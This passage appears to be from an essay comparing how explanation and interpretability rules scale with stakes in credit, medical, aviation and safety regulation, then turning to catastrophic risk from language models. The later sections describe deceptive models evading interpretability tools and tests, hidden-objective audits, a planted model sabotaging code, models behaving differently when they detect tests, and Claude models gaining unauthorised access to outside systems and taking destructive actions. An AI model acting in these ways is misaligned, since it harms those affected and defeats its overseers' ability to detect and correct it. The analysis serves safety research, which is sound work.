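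The Court therefore distinguishes transparency from explanation, and accepts a counterfactual as a possible form of explanation. Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI and automated decisions* (2025) discusses what this means for black-box models. An agency can produce a counterfactual even for these models by changing an input and running the model again. It is less clear that this fully meets the Court's standard, because telling a customer that a higher income would have led to approval does not describe everything the model did with their data.

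A company cannot withhold an explanation just by claiming that it would reveal a trade secret. Crowell & Moring's *Europe’s highest court compels disclosure of automated decision-making procedures and principles* (2025) explains that the company may have to show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer can see. Regulators also enforce the rules on automated credit decisions, and Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000 Fine* (2025) describes one such case.

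The phone contract also shows that the GDPR's threshold depends little on the amount of money at stake. The refusal of a contract costing €10 a month triggered the same right as the refusal of a mortgage would.

Adding a human reviewer can weaken the GDPR's right to an explanation. De Cooman argues that if a person effectively reviews each case before the decision, the decision is no longer fully automated, and the AI Act's right replaces the GDPR's. The AI Act's right does not cover the logic of the system. So a bank that adds human review because the stakes are high may owe applicants less information about its model. In *CJEU clarifies GDPR rights on automated decision-making and trade secrets* (2025), Covington expects courts to consider the ruling when they interpret Article 86 of the AI Act, which could narrow the gap between the two rights.

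### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a lender to notify a consumer of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses credit, it must give the specific reasons or tell the consumer how to obtain them. Saying only that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score is not enough.

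This requirement does not rise with the stakes. A consumer refused a store card is owed the same notice as one refused a mortgage. The main variation is that larger businesses are owed less. Those with revenues above $1 million get reasons only if they ask in writing.

The reasons must be the ones the lender actually used, so the law requires a kind of faithfulness. The official commentary on Regulation B describes acceptable ways to pick these reasons from a scoring system. One is to choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant. Suppose an applicant with a clean payment record and a home, but no steady income or savings, scores 3 points on the lender's card. If all sixteen possible combinations of the four facts are equally common, the average applicant gets 1.5 points for income and 1 for savings. This applicant gets none for either and is above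 average on the other two facts, so the notice would list income and savings.

Either of those would have been enough for approval, but the lender does not have to say so in the notice. An applicant with only a home would also see savings listed, although savings alone would bring them to just 3 points. The commentary does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, and it states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. American law thus requires a short feature attribution, which can help an applicant spot a false entry in their file, while the Court of Justice pointed towards a counterfactual.

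### Medical models and the FDA

The FDA, the American drug and device regulator, grades some models by *model risk*, which combines *model influence* (how much the model's output counts compared with other evidence) and *decision consequence* (how bad a wrong decision would be). The idea comes from a 2018 engineering standard, ASME V&V 40. The FDA adopted it in 2023 for simulations in applications to sell medical devices, but that guidance covers models built on physics or physiology, not stand-alone machine learning. In January 2025 the FDA proposed using it for AI that supports regulatory decisions about drugs.

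The 2025 draft gives two examples. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output alone determines which patients can go home after a dose and which need monitoring in hospital. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. In the other, a model checks whether vials contain the right amount of a drug. An error could be serious, but the manufacturer also tests a sample of vials before releasing a batch, so the model risk is medium.

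As the risk rises, the company has to provide stronger evidence that the model is credible. This evidence is mainly documentation about the model and its data, and tests of its performance. It may include explanations, but they are not required at any level of risk. If the evidence is too weak, the company can do more testing, change the model, add safeguards, or give the model less influence by collecting other evidence. This last option is easy to miss in a scale based on severity alone. For example, a hospital that adds an independent test relies less on the model, even though the model is no easier to understand.

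The law has three classes for AI in medical devices, and manufacturers generally need more evidence for higher classes. In a separate draft from January 2025, manufacturers are asked to describe the model, the data behind it and its performance in different groups of patients.

Explanation matters more in deciding which software counts as a device at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that gives doctors recommendations can be exempt from regulation as a device if, among other conditions, the doctors can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify. Guidance that the FDA published in 2022, and has since revised, also denied the exemption to software for time-critical decisions, on the grounds that doctors would have no time for such a review. Under that guidance, a good explanation could replace official scrutiny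 only when doctors had time to use it, so the imaginary sepsis alarm would not have qualified.

### Aircraft software

Aviation regulators grade conventional software by the worst effect its failure could have. The standard they accept, DO-178C (2011), sets more objectives and requires more thorough tests for software whose failure would be more dangerous.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
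|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition, shown to affect its decision independently |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each outcome of each decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Each statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

At Level D, engineers have to show that the software meets its overall requirements. From Level C upwards, they also have to trace the source code to detailed requirements and review it. This is close to a rule that higher stakes require more whole-model understanding, though by engineers rather than pilots.

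This arrangement does not work for neural networks. The code that runs a network is short and repetitive, so a handful of tests can exercise every line, whatever the weights are. But the network's behaviour depends on the weights, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement such as "warn the pilot when another aircraft is on a collision course". A network could therefore pass the coverage tests without anyone understanding it or testing it properly.

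The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes *learning assurance* in place of tracing in a concept paper whose second issue appeared in March 2024. Learning assurance means evidence about the data, the training process and how well the model performs on new inputs. The agency began consulting on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025.

EASA's AI levels classify systems by how authority is divided between people and the machine. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 the two work as a team, and at Level 3 the system acts much more independently. EASA considers the severity of a failure separately, so a system that only advises could still need very strong evidence if bad advice might cause a crash.

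The agency also distinguishes explanations by who needs them. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need information about the model and records of what it did. Pilots and controllers need clear, relevant and timely explanations. For systems that only gather or analyse information, existing rules for cockpit displays are enough. The agency requires explanations for the pilot once a system starts to support decisions. This requirement depends mainly on what the pilot has to do with the output, not on how severe a failure would be.

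### Where proofs earn credit

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows formal methods to replace some of the reviews and tests that the standard otherwise requires. The method must be *sound*, meaning that it never reports a property as proved when the property might be false. The fourth-placed verifier in the 2026 competition gave dozens of wrong or unsupported answers, so it would not meet that condition. Even with a sound method, engineers still have to test the software on the computer that will run it, because a proof about code does not cover hardware faults.

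DO-333 allows proof at every level but does not require it, even where failure would be catastrophic. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, is unusual in recommending formal proof more strongly as the stakes rise. It has four levels, based on how much a system has to reduce risk. It makes no recommendation for or against formal proof at the first level, recommends it at the second and third, and highly recommends it at the fourth. From the second level upwards, it also advises against using AI to correct faults.

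Regulators are also exploring proofs about neural networks. In a 2023 study, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. They examined properties such as whether a small change in the sensor readings could cause a large change in the estimate. Such proofs could support learning assurance, which has to establish more than stability.

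### What rises with the grade

| Rules | What sets the grade | Interpretability that rises | What else rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | A questionnaire | Explanations for refused clients, from Level II; staff training, from Level III | Expert review, human decisions, seniority of approval |
| EU AI Act | A list of uses and products | Information for operators and explanations for people affected, once a system is high-risk | Testing, documentation, human oversight |
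| GDPR | Full automation and a significant effect | Explanations, once both conditions hold | The right to human review |
| US credit rules | No grades for consumers | None, since every refusal needs reasons | Nothing |
| FDA's 2025 draft on drugs | Model influence and decision consequence | None that is compulsory | Testing and documentation |
| DO-178C | Worst effect of a failure | Engineers' understanding of the code, from Level C | Tests and independent checks |
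| EASA's concept paper | The system's authority and how critical it is | Explanations for pilots, once the system supports decisions | Learning assurance |
| IEC 61508 | How much risk the system must reduce | Formal proof | Stricter design and testing methods |

These rules entitle people to a per-prediction explanation when a decision is of a certain kind, but they don't require a fuller explanation when a decision of that kind is more serious. This fits the argument that people are owed reasons so that they can contest a decision. Requirements for whole-model understanding rise with the stakes mainly for staff and engineers. Requirements for formal guarantees rise only in an engineering standard, where people have usually written down what the system must do.

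Both Canada and the EU rely on human review for their most consequential decisions. In Johnson's experiment, people took longer when more depended on the answer but were no better at resisting wrong advice. Canada requires training for reviewers, and the AI Act requires them to know about the risk of trusting a system too much. Neither requires reviewers to catch a minimum share of the system's errors.

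## Catastrophic stakes and large language models

Some researchers fear that advanced language models could cause far greater harm than a refused loan or even a plane crash. A model might help somebody build a biological weapon, or act against its developers in ways they can't reverse. If requirements rise with the stakes, they should be strictest for these models, where all three properties are also hardest to obtain. Nobody can read a network with billions of weights, a model's written reasoning often leaves out what drove its answer, and verifiers struggle even with transformers of under 100,000 parameters.

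### Some parts of a model or every part

The safety researcher Evan Hubinger distinguishes two kinds of knowledge about a model in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022). With *best-case transparency*, researchers can choose a part of the model and work out what it does. With *worst-case transparency*, they can tell whether something exists anywhere in the model. For example, "this neuron detects cats" is a best-case claim, while "some neuron detects cats" is a worst-case claim that can be shown false only by ruling out every neuron. Confirming that nothing on the lender's card depends on race is easy because the card has only four rows.

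Language models have far more to check. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, writes that the company's researchers found over 30 million features in its medium-sized model Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more. If so, they had found about 3% or less of Sonnet's features.

Hubinger also distinguishes between inspecting a finished model, following how its parts develop during training, and training the model to change what interpretability tools find. The third use can make a tool unreliable. Suppose a tool detects that a model values gold coins, and developers train the model until the tool stops detecting this. The model may no longer value gold coins, or it may still value them in a form the tool can't detect. A tool is *robust to training* if it remains accurate after developers have trained the model using the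 tool's output.

The two distinctions give eight levels, with the higher numbers generally harder to reach.

| | Main parts of the model | Any part, if the model is not deceptive | Any part, even if the model is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the finished model | 1 | 4 | No separate level |
| Follow its training | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Train on the tool's output | 3 | 6 | 8 |

A model is *deceptive* in this sense if it behaves well in training only because it is playing along with the training process. Hubinger expects inspecting a finished deceptive model to be as hard as tracking how it develops during training, so the table does not give such inspection a separate level.

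Assessing a catastrophic risk requires knowing a model's worst-case behavior, because even rare failures matter. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10 million uses. A million random tests would have less than a 10% chance of revealing the behavior, but if people used the model a billion times a day, it would happen about 100 times a day. Testing would be even less reliable for a deceptive model, which could behave well in every situation that looked like a test.

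Best-case transparency can't rule out deception, which could be in parts nobody has understood or in the way well-understood parts interact. Hubinger adds that a model aware of such tools could use simple strategies against them, such as rarely thinking about deception until something very strange happens.

Levels 4 and 5 have a related weakness. People can rely on them only if they already know the model is not deceptive, and finding that out takes level 7. Hubinger hopes level 6 offers a way round this. If deception has some precondition, such as caring about outcomes far in the future, developers could train that out before deception develops. Hubinger grants that removing this precondition may not be enough, because a model with short-term aims might still cooperate with later versions of itself.

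When a risk is catastrophic, people need assurance about every case, but that assurance doesn't have to come from examining the model's internals. A model that can't send anything out of a sealed computer may be unable to cause a catastrophe, whatever its aims are. How much transparency people need therefore depends on how much freedom they give the model.

### Whether interpretability could reliably catch deception

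Amodei thinks people should understand these systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. One reason is that a model's behaviour is poor evidence of whether it is deceptive, and Amodei compares relying on it to asking people whether they are terrorists. Another reason is that developers can currently discover a *jailbreak*, a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, only by trying it. If they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

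Amodei's long-term aim is a "brain scan" that would very probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct what they found, and scan it again. Anthropic aims for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei was confident that a sophisticated and reliable method would exist within five to ten years, but thought extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He thought export controls on computer chips might allow another year or two to develop the method.

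Yet Amodei opposed making such scans compulsory, because the practice was so new that nobody knew what a law should require. He preferred a rule that companies disclose how they test their models, including how they use interpretability. A method that met the target of reliably finding most problems would be very valuable, but it could still miss the one that leads to a catastrophe.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, used to think that interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards against deceptive AI and has since changed position. Nanda gives several reasons for doubt:

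- Current tools miss features and leave some of a model's behaviour unexplained.
- Alongside its clean mechanisms, a model seems to contain a huge number of messy special cases.
- Failing to find deception proves little, and nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough, or 99.99%.
- A capable model might learn to arrange its internal activity so that the tools can't read it.

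Nanda doesn't think tests of behaviour are reliable either, warns against holding them to a stricter standard than interpretability, and recommends combining many imperfect checks. A probe on internal activity takes little enough computation to run all the time, and when it flags something, a more demanding check can follow. Interpretability can also suggest explanations for strange behaviour, which researchers can then test in other ways.

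An extra check helps only if it catches dangerous actions that the others miss. A deceptive model makes it more likely that the checks will miss the same actions, because it would have a reason to evade every check it knew about.

Amodei and Nanda disagree less than it may seem. Like Nanda, Amodei wants to use scans alongside other methods, and he says that partial progress helps. They mainly disagree over a forecast of how reliable interpretability can become, and Nanda admits that AI systems doing the research themselves might change the answer. Orgad and colleagues argue that without interpretability, nobody can fully establish that a model is aligned, meaning that its aims match human goals. This is compatible with Nanda's view, since interpretability could be necessary without being enough.

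### Proofs for open-ended systems

Another group of researchers wants proofs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose building AI systems from the start so that somebody can verify them. Their approach has three parts:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
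3. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

This would be a formal guarantee about consequences, which is much more ambitious than a proof that an image's label stays the same.

The main objection is that nobody can specify harm for a system that accepts any request. A paragraph about chemistry may be harmless to a student but give somebody making a weapon the last missing step, so a specification would have to describe readers and what they already know. The number of inputs is also enormous, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 possible requests of a thousand tokens. Finally, a proof that relies on a faulty world model carries over the model's mistakes, just as the guarantee for the compressed collision-avoidance table preserves any mistake in the original.

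Proving things has become much easier, however. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. This weakens the complaint that proofs about complex systems would take people too long to write. It does much less to answer the objection about specifications, because "do no serious harm" has no exact statement to start from, as Fermat's Last Theorem did.

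A more modest aim is to give exact accounts of small parts of a model on limited sets of inputs. Researchers would find the mechanism behind a fault, change it, and prove that the fault can't occur for any input in the set and that the model's behavior on the set is otherwise unchanged. Software engineers can similarly prove that certain routines in a web browser never misuse memory, even though they can't prove that the browser will never crash.

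This is a more realistic goal, but for catastrophic risks it has the same limit as best-case transparency. The dangerous input may lie outside every set that anyone has examined, and guarantees about individual sets provide a guarantee about the whole only if those sets cover every input that matters.

### Looking for a planted objective

Researchers can put a hidden aim into a model to test whether people can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to please the automated scorers that developers use in training, even where those scorers were known to make mistakes, and to avoid revealing this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim.

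Three of the four teams found it. They had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only exchange messages with the model. Describing an exercise of this kind, Amodei says that some successful teams used interpretability tools productively. The comparison doesn't show how much those tools contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

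Suppose an audit finds three-quarters of hidden aims and never raises a false alarm. If people thought there was a 10% chance that a model had a dangerous hidden aim, a clean audit would reduce that chance to about 2.7%. The audit would be useful, but few people would accept a 2.7% chance of an aim that could lead to catastrophe. Three successes in four attempts would also be far too few to establish the audit's success rate, and an aim planted for a test may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

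Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a later exercise that went worse. By April 2026, Anthropic had tested its auditing process on four deliberately misaligned models. The most recent one introduced flaws into code, but only after people had used it several times with the same external memory file. The audit missed this behavior, even though nobody had trained the model to hide it.

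Anthropic considers this consistent with its statement that its audits may miss behaviour that is rare or absent in the situations they cover. It adds that such a model would do no harm in the company's current use, which never triggers the behaviour. This is true only while the use stays the same, and Anthropic acknowledges that a new tool could change it. The failure illustrates the difference between best-case and worst-case transparency, because the auditors could have described everything they saw correctly and still missed the danger.

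### How developers use internal evidence

Before releasing a model, developers publish a *system card*, which reports their tests. Anthropic also publishes reports on the risk that a model will act harmfully on its own. For Claude Mythos Preview, the company separately assessed how likely the model was to attempt harmful actions and how likely such attempts were to succeed despite monitoring and security. It then combined the evidence and judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

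Evidence from inside the model played a small part in this. When discussing earlier models, Anthropic says only that it is "further reassured" by a limited amount of such work. Another Anthropic risk report lists "exploratory interpretability" alongside the model's ability to commit sabotage and how faithful its written reasoning is.

Internal evidence has been more useful for checking the results of behavioural tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic therefore suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests in Mythos Preview and repeated some of the tests. The model cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic says it has no direct evidence that this method would reveal a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

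The company measured the same problem in a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. An automated investigator examined the model's internal activity in each test conversation, and a judge scored the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that recognising a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the conversations reached that score, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Readers therefore know that the tests are less representative of real use, but not how much to discount them.

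Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and Anthropic reports that internal evidence indicated the model was aware that these actions broke the rules. This matters because a model that misunderstands a rule needs a different correction from one that disregards it.

Mythos Preview is also a real example of the gold-coin problem. Anthropic tries to avoid rewarding or penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, so that the reasoning stays informative. But a technical error in Mythos Preview's training let rewards depend on that text in 8% of episodes, which may have taught the model to leave some things out.

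None of this sets a required level of interpretability. Anthropic's method for Mythos Preview has no minimum score for internal evidence. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, not for how well people understand a model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks even the capability thresholds are vague. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he says that Anthropic's risk ratings "continue to ultimately be a function of vibes", though they usually lead to good decisions. He also asks what result in a biology test would have triggered stricter rules.

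The ratings also didn't determine how widely Anthropic released its models.

| Model, 2026 | Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Very low, but higher than before | A limited set of partners |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September | Low, which is worse than very low | Everyone for Fable, vetted users for Mythos |

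Anthropic gave the model with the better rating a narrower release. It explains that it restricted Mythos Preview because of a large increase in capabilities. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic therefore limited access mainly because of what people might do with the models, not because it understood them too little.

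The rating got worse because of behaviour that people discovered afterwards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models attributes the change to uncertainty after recent incidents. Anthropic later counted four in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests had found three of them. The fourth, from January 2026, turned up only in August because the first search had missed some transcripts, which shows that it is hard to establish that something never happened, even from records that people can read.

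Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument into eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about is "very unlikely". The report bases this on experience with earlier models, attempts to create misaligned models on purpose, the details of training, and the alignment assessment. Another is that if such misalignment did exist, the safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on the absence of hidden misalignment, a worst-case claim that most of the company's evidence can't establish.

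### When nobody can reach the required level

Nobody has shown that any current language model is transparent in a way that would still work if the model were deceptive. Anyone who thinks catastrophic stakes require this kind of transparency must either oppose the most dangerous uses or make them less dangerous.

Refusing to release a model is the simplest response, but it doesn't stop the developer from using the model itself. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely for research, model training and security before any customer had access. In its August report, the company considers catastrophic harm from customers' use unlikely compared with harm from its own. A requirement that applies only at release would therefore come too late for the use that worries the company most. Refusal may also leave the field to a less careful competitor, which is one of Amodei's reasons for wanting a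 national lead large enough to give up some of it for safety.

Narrowing the use can be a better response if the restriction addresses the risk in question. Vetting customers reduces misuse, but it does little about a model with dangerous aims of its own. That risk requires limits on what the model can access and change. Anthropic doesn't let Mythos Preview manage access controls, but says it can't rely on such limits alone to rule out any of the harms it considered. The cybersecurity incidents show that limits can also fail.

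Formal guarantees may be more useful for these limits than for the model itself. "Nothing leaves this computer except through this channel" is far easier to specify than "the model does no harm", and it concerns ordinary software, for which formal methods are much more mature. People can also restrict a model to work that a separate program can check. If a model produces a formal proof and a trusted checker accepts it, people can rely on the proof without knowing the model's goals.

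Developers mostly choose the remaining option and accept other evidence, such as tests, monitoring and experience with earlier models. This is reasonable where errors are visible and reversible, as with most faults in code. Such evidence is much weaker for catastrophes, because the absence of past catastrophes can't show how a more capable model will behave. Anthropic gave less weight to its experience with earlier models for Mythos Preview because the increase in capabilities was larger than before.

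Outsiders also have trouble judging this evidence. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need a model's weights, which companies usually keep secret for the most powerful systems. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* finds that some of the main results depend on internal tests or set-ups that others can't access, and that this is common in the industry. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, add that companies often test different things, or run the same test under different conditions. Unless independent auditors get access to the weights and enough time to examine them, accepting other evidence largely means accepting the developer's own account of it.
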